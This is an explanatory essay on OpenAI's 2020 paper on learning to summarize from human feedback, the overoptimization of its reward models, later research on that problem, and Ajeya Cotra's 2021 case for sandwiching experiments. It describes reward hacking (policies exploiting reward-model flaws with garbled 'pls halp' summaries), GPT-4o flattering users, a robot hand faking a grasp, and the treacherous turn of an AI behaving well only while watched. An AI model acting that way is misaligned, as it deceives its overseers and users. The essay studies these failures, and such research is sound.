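# OpenAI's 2020 paper on learning to summarize from human feedback, and what it taught about optimizing a reward model too hard

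## The 2020 experiment: how the models were trained and how well they did

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model toward goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write as a formula. People compare the model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which output they prefer. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well with the second. In September 2020 nine researchers at OpenAI used RLHF on language models that summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reported that paid labelers preferred the models' summaries to the ones the posters had written. They also found that training further to raise the predicted score made the summaries worse, even as the score kept rising. OpenAI later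 used much the same method for models that follow instructions.

### Why imitation falls short

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2020, the usual way to train one to summarize was to fine-tune it on human-written summaries, which raises the probability it gives to similar text. But this training doesn't directly reward quality. It doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both are tokens that differ from the example. It also trains the model to imitate careless summaries along with careful ones. And although the model is trained only on human text, it has to continue its own text when it writes, so a bad start can lead it into situations its training didn't cover.

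Researchers usually scored the results with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE is a poor measure of quality. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from models trained only to imitate people, ROUGE matched the labelers' choice about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When both came from the feedback-trained models, it was no better than chance.

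### The 2019 attempt

Six of the nine researchers had tried to replace ROUGE with human judgment a year earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on about 60,000 choices by labelers from Scale AI, who picked the best of four summaries each time. The labelers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read", Reddit's name for a summary) 96% of the time.

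The model had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, though it did learn to skip a greeting at the top and copy from further down. Copying has a benefit, since a sentence copied whole usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 of the Reddit summaries themselves and found 26 accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model that had only imitated human summaries. But accuracy can't fully explain the copying. The labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. Nobody had told them to penalize copying, and checking for copied text is quick.

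The agreement figures fit that account. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. (The main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix lists 46% as the labelers' agreement with one another, so the main text seems to have used the wrong row.) Ziegler and colleagues blamed much of the problem on collecting labels while the model trained, since a careless labeler's choices might shape the reward before anyone noticed. They planned to collect labels in batches next time.

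### The training pipeline

The 2020 project started with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The team filtered about three million Reddit posts down to 123,169 whose TL;DRs were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts concern relationships. The team then fine-tuned the models to imitate the TL;DRs, which produced the supervised baseline. The TL;DRs also served as the reference summaries for later comparisons.

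Labelers then compared summaries two at a time and picked the better one. The summaries came from the human-written references, the supervised baselines and successive versions of the model in training, with no systematic plan for which to include.

The reward model learned from these choices. It starts as a copy of the supervised baseline with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), the score of summary y for post x. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

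$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap between two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores one summary a point above another, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring summary, since σ(1) is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler agrees and 1.31 if not, in which case training pulls the two scores toward each other. A gap of zero predicts an even chance, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't affect the predictions, because only the gaps matter, so the team shifted the scores at the end to give the reference summaries an average of zero.

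Given a summary and an altered version that swapped the people's roles, the larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time. It was also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time.

The last stage trains the policy, which is what reinforcement learning calls the model that acts, here by choosing each next token. The policy starts as the supervised baseline. It reads a post, writes a summary and receives a single score at the end. OpenAI ran this for a million summaries per model. The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes outputs with better-than-expected scores more likely and keeps each update small. Unlike in 2019, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. The full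 reward also contains a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_RL is the probability that the policy gives to the summary, and π_SFT is the probability that the supervised baseline gives to it. The team set β to 0.05, so a summary 100 times likelier under the policy than under the baseline loses 0.05 × log(100), or about 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the baseline. The final 6.7B policy had a KL of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7 points. At that KL, a typical summary was about a million times likelier under the policy than under the baseline, or about 1.4 times likelier per token over forty-odd tokens.

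Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It rewards variety, which encourages the policy to explore and deters it from settling on one kind of output. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are most likely to be reliable.

### The labelers

After 2019, the team put much of its effort into its labelers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, not by the summary, so nobody earned more by rushing. New labelers started with a paid training round, where they learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some of the comparisons and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasional video calls, and let the weakest performers go.

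Labelers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. This exposes ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story would resolve without noticing. The code and data release, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), includes an example, a post by a driver after a collision in the Netherlands. The car had slid two or three meters, which a model's summary turned into "2-3m damage", and the labeler asked in a note whether fast driving caused the accident. The labeler wrote "Unclear what happened." about the driver's own summary, but still chose it after seeing the post. The release reports 64,832 comparisons on Reddit posts.

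The team kept the process manageable by working in batches. They sent a large set of comparisons to labelers, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained new policies, and then sent out the next set. This gave them time to look at the labels before training a model on them.

On a subset containing only pairs from the 1.3B supervised baseline, where the team had the most researcher labels, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones because guessing gives 50% agreement with two options instead of four. Across the whole training set, labeler-researcher agreement is estimated at 73%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Some of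 the remaining disagreement is noise in the task itself, since researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison first.

The evidence that careful labeling fixed the 2019 failure is circumstantial, although the team clearly regarded it as a main lesson. The 2020 models were also bigger, and every policy started from the supervised baseline. In 2019, that starting point alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%, although the labelers that year liked the result less. No experiment in the 2020 paper separates these causes. The closest test was dropping the labelers who agreed least with the team, which did not improve the reward model. That tells us little about what would have happened with careless labelers throughout.

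### Results

The main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the reference summary for the same post. They preferred summaries from the 1.3B model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7B model trained on feedback, the figure was about 70%.

Part of that margin comes from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies drifted toward the longest the task allowed. The team fitted a statistical model that predicts each choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the results at equal length. The 6.7B model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. Copying does not explain the win, because the feedback model's summaries overlapped slightly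 less with the original posts than the supervised baseline's did (46% of word pairs against 49%).

In a separate round, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7B feedback model earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the reference summaries. The gain was largest in coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included. OpenAI judged that its models had probably not reached human level, because the reference summaries were not the best that people can write.

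The team also gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. The ratings from Stiennon and colleagues look like this:

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit training only | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B feedback model, Reddit training only | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised model, news training | 300 | 5.40 |
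| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model came close to a model trained on news summaries while writing little more than half as much, which is decent evidence that it had learned something about summarizing in general and not just about Reddit. However, the bottom row shows that copying three sentences beats the references, so nearly matching the references is not much of an achievement. The researchers reviewed 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences, and mostly agreed with the labelers. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were originally highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

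The reinforcement learning run for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days, and labelers spent thousands of hours on the training data.

### Were the judges independent?

The labelers who judged the final models came from the same workforce whose choices had trained the reward model. A model trained on a group's preferences should please that group more than a model that wasn't. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because it shows that the model learned the labelers' preferences but not that the labelers were judging the right thing.

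On the comparisons behind the headline results, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. So the 2019 problem, in which labelers rewarded something the researchers did not want, had largely gone away. The team also ran the final evaluations on posts it had not used to select models.

The checks can't provide an outside opinion. The paper defines its task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and the team trained the labelers to share those judgments. The supervised baseline learned only from summaries that Reddit posters had written, and people trained to apply a different standard then rated it lower. The news results have the same weakness, because the same workforce rated them. I think the 61% and 43% show that the method can move a model a long way toward a standard that its designers have managed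 to explain to other people. Nobody asked ordinary Reddit readers to compare the summaries, so we don't know whether they would have seen as large a difference.

### Was reinforcement learning needed?

The method trains a model of what people prefer and then uses it for reinforcement learning, but human feedback can be used without this combination. We can't tell from good summaries alone which part of the method made them good. For instance, if labelers can mark which words in a summary are wrong, one could train on those marks directly and skip the complicated reinforcement learning stage.

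The team also tried best-of-N, which draws N summaries from the supervised baseline and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without any reinforcement learning. In an appendix, they report that labelers found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good at the same average reward. This suggests that much of the quality came from the reward model, and that PPO's main benefit was convenience, since the trained policy can produce a good summary without writing dozens and discarding most of them.

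Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to reinforcement learning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) found that methods that keep generating and scoring new summaries consistently beat methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and therefore easier to learn. If that is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

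The larger weakness in the 2020 evidence is a missing baseline. The feedback models drew on thousands of hours of careful, paid human work, while the supervised models learned from free TL;DRs of mixed quality. In a fair comparison, labelers would have spent the same amount of time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left the comparison out because it was too expensive. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore reflects a difference in budget as well as method, and the paper gives no way to separate their effects. OpenAI did pay for demonstrations on its next project, InstructGPT, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues could compare feedback training with imitation of labelers' own writing.

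### The open reproduction

For some years, few people outside OpenAI could check the result, because it depended heavily on small engineering choices. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline using OpenAI's released data and the open Pythia models, and documented more than 20 of these choices. One was to give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that didn't end properly, because the reward model's score for it wouldn't be meaningful.

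The main pattern from the original paper appeared again. Bigger models wrote better summaries, the best 6.9B model beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and PPO outperformed the supervised models at every summary length. Two of the 1B runs over-optimized the reward model, a problem described in the original paper. They earned high rewards, but their summaries lost to the references more than 80% of the time.

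OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged these comparisons instead of a panel of people, so the 80% is not comparable with the 70% from 2020. Using GPT-3.5 does ease the worry about independence a little, because the reward model was not trained on its choices. But GPT-3.5 also favored the PPO models more as their summaries got longer, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased toward length. Researchers still use the Reddit task to test new variants of RLHF. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports that plain PPO on a 2.8B Pythia model beat the supervised baseline 70% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge, and that its own variant raised this to 79%.

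## What happened when the reward model was optimized too hard

The policies behind the headline results stayed fairly close to the supervised baseline. A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons must eventually start giving useless scores, so Stiennon and colleagues also tested policies that moved much further from the baseline to find where this happens. They trained a range of policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, rm3, using different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. A smaller β penalizes the policy less for moving away from the baseline, so it allows harder optimization. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

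Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers' preference for them first fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Eventually the predicted scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so higher scores went with worse summaries. In its post on the project, OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries. The scores were therefore a usable guide up to roughly that level, and optimizing for higher ones made the summaries worse. Optimizing a proxy past the point where the thing it stands for starts to decline is called overoptimization.

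### The overoptimized summaries

An appendix to the paper shows eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the baseline. Even a summary that uses all 48 tokens is typically about 180 times more likely per token under this policy than under the baseline. In one post, a 28-year-old man in San Jose wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summary of a post about a broken fridge reads "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

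All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "dumbass". They all end with a plea, most often "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues remark that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts. This is true of the topics but less true of the details. For example, the man in San Jose gave no logistical reasons for waiting, and nothing in his post was stubborn.

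### Why the scores went wrong

According to the label counts in the appendix, rm3 was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and the most heavily optimized summaries among them had a KL of only about 3. Probably no labeler had judged a summary ending in "pls halp", so rm3's score for one was an extrapolation from ordinary summaries. Some extrapolated scores are too low and others too high. Reinforcement learning favors high-scoring summaries, so it produces more of the ones whose scores are too high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that a reward model must predict the existing labels well and also stay reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization favors.

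Some of the reward model's errors could be measured in advance, including its bias toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of adding "What should I do?" to reference summaries from r/tifu, a part of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The final 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where the poster often does want advice, so a small model could easily have learned to reward such questions everywhere. A policy that exploits this bias hard enough might well end every summary with a plea. This clearly resembles what happened when a policy was optimized against rm3, but the test used a later reward model, so the connection is a guess.

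The 6.7B reward model did better, scoring the original higher about 75% of the time. But when given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it scored the repeated version higher about 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

### Best-of-N and the meaning of KL

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N summaries, also optimizes against the reward model. The paper gives a formula for how far this moves the output from the baseline:

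$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the baseline's summaries that score below a given one. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1), so the log ratio of the two densities is log N + (N−1)·log u. The average of log u over best-of-N draws is −1/N, so the KL is log N − (N−1)/N. With N = 8 the KL is 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.2, and with N = 512 it is 6.24 − 1.00 = 5.2. It grows so slowly that reaching the final 6.7B policy's KL of 14 this way would take about 3.3 million samples per post.

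The formula assumes that the samples are all different. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound on the true KL and can be far off. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N gets. The formula is accurate when repeated samples are rare, as they probably are for summaries that run to dozens of tokens.

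Best-of-N depends only on how a metric ranks the summaries, so it can fairly compare metrics with different scales. Stiennon and colleagues used it to optimize ROUGE, the field's standard metric, and three reward models, with N as high as 2,048. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, so overoptimization was not unique to learned rewards.

When PPO and best-of-N reached the same average reward from the reward model, and so about the same quality, PPO had moved further from the baseline, as measured by KL. A KL of 5 is therefore a lot of optimization for best-of-N but not much for PPO. A policy can change in ways that don't affect quality, and these changes still add to its KL.

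### Why a fixed reward model was good enough

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents in simulated environments and found that a reward model trained in advance and then frozen could lead to bizarre behavior. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. OpenAI trained every policy in the 2020 paper against a fixed reward model, yet the results were good.

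The KL penalty is part of the explanation. The 2017 method didn't have one, and in the experiment with rm3, optimizing against the same reward model produced good summaries or absurd ones depending on β. Larger models probably helped too. Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.8%, while doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1%.

The training data suggest another reason. These are the distances that Stiennon and colleagues list for some of their policies:

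| How the summaries were produced | KL from the supervised baseline |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, scored by rm3 | 1.2 |
| Best of 512, scored by rm3 | 5.2 |
| PPO against rm3, β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
| PPO against rm3, β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| PPO against rm3, β = 0.05 | 19.0 |
| PPO against the final 1.3B reward model, β = 0.05 | 18.0 |
| PPO against the final 6.7B reward model, β = 0.05 | 14.0 |
| The overoptimized policy in the appendix | 250 |

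Before training the final reward models, the team sent labelers summaries from the three PPO policies it had trained against rm3. About 12,000 of the final comparisons, nearly a fifth of the total, include at least one such summary. In 8,293 of them, both summaries came from the same policy, at a KL of either 9.4 or 19. The final policies reached KLs of 18 and 14, so they stayed within a range that labelers had already covered. Labelers could also mark down any bad habits that rm3 had rewarded.

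Nobody trained a final reward model without those comparisons, so we can only infer that they made the difference. If that inference is right, the 2017 warning holds up better than it first appears. OpenAI kept the reward model fixed during each run, but it did mix human feedback with reinforcement learning between runs, in large batches.

### Fitting curves to the rise and fall

Measuring precisely how quality changes with optimization takes so many human labels that it is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6B reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project on following instructions. They called this the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, which they then used to train and test smaller proxy reward models of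 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose and then fell, and simple formulas fit it well. With d standing for √KL, they are:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the damage builds up. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero, with all the gains lost, at twice that d, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve turns down more gently and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N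 = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the predicted gain is real, but true quality still keeps rising. Noise of this kind can explain why quality lags behind the prediction but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. The same explanation fits the 2020 summaries.

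Larger reward models withstood optimization better. For reinforcement learning, a could stay the same at every size, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, though less predictably, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, as the 6B and 1.2B policies peaked at almost the same KL.

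A stronger KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given KL the gold score was no better than it was without a penalty. The penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, then β in the 2020 experiment determined where on the curve each policy ended up but did not raise the curve, and a team could do as well by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment. Finding that moment would still require human judgments, because the proxy's score doesn't show where the curve peaks.

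A gold model also can't reproduce every way the process fails with people. Labelers sometimes prefer what merely looks right. In the 2017 work, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is a later case in which approval diverged from real benefit. In Gao's setup, the gold model is right by definition, so there is no gap between what it prefers and what is actually good. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao's team cautions that the curves may not hold for models that can.

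### Later attempts to avoid the problem

In experiments up to late 2026, several remedies have delayed or reduced overoptimization, but none has eliminated it. A common one is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models so that the policy gains less from exploiting any one model's mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that ensembles work better when their members were pretrained separately than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles fail in some cases, because their members share some errors. For example, if the labelers' choices taught every member to favor length, the average will favor length too.

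Collecting fresh labels is closer to what OpenAI did in 2020. Gao and colleagues had predicted from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b·d·log k to the gold score, assuming a and b stay constant from round to round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7B gold model. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the supervised baseline each time was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage. OpenAI had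 done both in 2020, apparently without testing the alternatives.

Another response is to get rid of the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives train the policy directly on the comparisons, which leaves no separate score to exploit, but they still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in √KL fit about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. These results count against the idea that a separate reward model causes the problem, since a policy trained directly on a limited set of comparisons still has to extrapolate from them.

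Theorists have tried to guarantee that overoptimization won't happen, usually through pessimism, which subtracts the reward model's uncertainty from its score so that the policy gains nothing by producing outputs the reward model is unsure about. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that such methods have strong theoretical bounds but are rarely usable in practice, while the practical methods lack guarantees. It offers a guarantee for DPO that doesn't require knowing the distribution behind the training data.

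Reward models still learn odd preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, much as rm3 rewarded pleas for help. The paper finds that a policy's internal activations differ clearly when it is exploiting the reward model, and proposes feeding those activations to the reward model during training.

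*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the amount of data to the amount of optimization it can support, which is useful for planning a project like OpenAI's. It derives a limit on the gain in true reward that grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The reasoning resembles best-of-N. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and selecting it uses a KL of roughly log N, which is why √KL appears so often in these curves. But the comparisons can only identify good outputs among those they cover, so optimizing beyond a KL of about log M gains nothing more and risks exploiting errors.

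They tested the part of this law about data with a 70B gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes them. M and √M fit far worse. Under either logarithmic fit, peak reward rises slowly with more data. If we ignore the formula's other constants, ten times as many comparisons as OpenAI collected in 2020 would raise peak reward by only about a tenth.

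Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they list policy training and human preferences among the things still to test. Gao and Wolf also used gold models in place of human judges, and the DPO study used GPT-4. Of these studies, only the 2020 experiment had people judge the summaries.

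## 2021: Ajeya Cotra's case for aligning narrowly superhuman models

People can check a summary of a Reddit post by reading the post, but much of the work they might want from an AI model is harder to check. At the end of the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the output, and suggested training other models to help people judge it. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took up the same problem in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She argued that researchers worried about advanced AI should start practicing on this problem with the models they already had. The summarization paper was the closest existing example of such work she could find.

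### Health advice from GPT-3

Cotra's main example is GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Its training data included a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough for it to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it tended to write whatever a random internet user might write next. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had.

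Cotra calls a model narrowly superhuman if it could outdo some particular group of people at a particular task, even if others could do better. Doctors, for example, might still give better advice than GPT-3. In the long run, people will need some way to supervise or trust systems more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and Cotra saw aligning narrowly superhuman models as practice for that.

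The task should also be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple formula or program gives an adequate training signal. Giving health advice is fuzzy because there is no rule for deciding which of two pieces of advice is better. Go is not fuzzy, since the winner is clear from the rules. That was enough to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, even though it makes moves that top players might not recognize as good.

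### How the summarization paper scored

Cotra proposed projects in which researchers pick a fuzzy task that an existing model could probably do better than some reference group, such as crowd workers. The researchers then look for a way for that group to train the model to do the task better than its members can, and ideally better than they could recognize without help. Cotra classes this as reward learning. The method can't depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, and making the model larger doesn't count, because that adds ability instead of drawing out what the model already has. For scalability, the researchers should argue or show that the human work wouldn't grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. For robustness, they should study the trained model and remove any bad habits, such as lying.

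Cotra knew of no paper that did all of this. She thought the summarization paper did the easier version of reward learning and a little of the rest. Its models wrote better summaries than one reference group, the Reddit posters. They did not go beyond what the labelers could evaluate, except that OpenAI's training and quality control got more out of the labelers than naively using their ratings would have. Cotra considered this exception straightforward but meaningful.

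The paper made no explicit argument about scalability, but Cotra thought the method was general enough to work on much harder tasks, especially if people broke the tasks into parts. It addressed robustness by showing the strange summaries that come from optimizing the reward model too hard and using the KL penalty to prevent them.

When a commenter suggested that this kind of research was already standard, Cotra gave a stricter definition: the model must be able to outperform its trainers' evaluations, not just their demonstrations. She didn't think anyone had published work that met it. A labeler who couldn't have written a good summary can often still recognize one, and that is enough to train a model to write better summaries than humans do. But once labelers can't tell which output is better, more of their feedback doesn't help.

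### Sandwiching

If nobody can judge a model's work, nobody can tell whether a method for supervising it has succeeded. Cotra proposed choosing tasks where one group of people is less capable than the model and another is more capable, then trying to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. She called this sandwiching.

One of Cotra's examples is a model that writes short functions to solve programming puzzles. Researchers first train it on demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers to see how well it can do under competent supervision. Then they look for a process that people who can't code could use to train it equally well. In a comment, Cotra agreed that the experts must have no part in this second round of training, and said she should have stressed this more. If the training included any of the engineers' data, researchers would learn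 little about what people who can't code could do alone.

The non-programmers would get other kinds of help. Models could explain technical terms to them, or find and summarize relevant papers. Many people could each take a small part of the problem. The coding model could explain its choices in simpler terms, perhaps in a debate with another model. Researchers could also get better at training the workers and filtering out their mistakes. OpenAI had trained and filtered its labelers well in 2020, but partly by teaching them the researchers' own judgments, which a sandwiching experiment rules out.

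Sandwiching stops being possible once a model is better than everyone at the task. Cotra guessed that if a method had worked in several domains and for people at several skill levels, it would probably keep working when a model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. She was very unsure what would happen beyond that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, read a draft and thought this step needed far more care. A method might work in the experiment only because the model couldn't yet represent human psychology in detail, the researchers had applied very little optimization, or testing looked just like training. The overoptimized summaries of 2020 are a small example of a method failing under more optimization, and labelers noticed the problem only because they could read the posts.

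### Why the work might reduce risk

Cotra saw three ways for this research to lower the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The most practical is that researchers would gain know-how. If future alignment methods learn from human feedback, a lot will depend on details such as who the judges are, how much they practice and what questions they answer. People would also have better assistants as AI advances, and could get trustworthy forecasts and research help from them while dealing with the next, more powerful systems. Finally, the research might find a long-term solution to alignment, or test the ones that theorists had proposed.

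Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, thought that the know-how and the better assistants would probably arrive anyway. Cotra replied that a long-term solution would probably arrive anyway too, and that the benefit in every case came from getting there sooner. She guessed that without a push from people concerned about long-term risk, the work would start a couple of years later and there would be less of it.

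Cotra used the summarization paper as her evidence. Paul Christiano led that project because of his concerns about long-term alignment. She thought it reasonably likely that without him, nobody would have published a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. She had discussed the ideas with Christiano at length, so this is an informed guess, but she gives no other support for it in the post. A year's head start also matters much more if powerful AI comes soon than if it takes decades.

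### Objections and replies

Many researchers consider the treacherous turn the most dangerous failure. In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well during training because it knows that people are watching, then causes harm once they can't stop it. Training GPT-3 to give good health advice doesn't obviously help with that. Cotra agreed that this was a weakness, but replied that no other line of work both tackled treachery directly and was as easy to expand. She added that milder forms of treachery would probably show up first and give researchers something to study, and that a good part of the risk came from more mundane failures. Her reply is a reasonable way to choose between research programs, but it doesn't show that any of them will work. In a footnote, she allowed that a reader might think any approach that doesn't address treachery directly is doomed.

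Another worry was that this work looks a lot like product development. Cotra pointed out that companies choose the easiest profitable tasks, scale models up when that is cheaper, and rely on hacks that work for only one product. A sandwiching project, by contrast, deliberately avoids using the best available reviewers. This defense works less well for the summarization paper, which used the best labelers OpenAI could find and train.

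Useful demonstrations might also attract money to AI in general and speed it up. Cotra estimated that total spending on AI was about 100 times the spending on this kind of alignment research, so an extra dollar of research would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the research. She thought that was unlikely, but she admitted that exciting demos attract more investment than written arguments do, and this worry made her somewhat less enthusiastic.

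The sharpest criticism came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth in the comments. People sometimes approve of things that only look good, so Wentworth expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to be useless or worse. Wentworth also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demos, because investors and engineers make the same mistake. Wentworth liked sandwiching because it has an outside check, but gave 80% odds that nobody could solve it in a general way without major conceptual progress.

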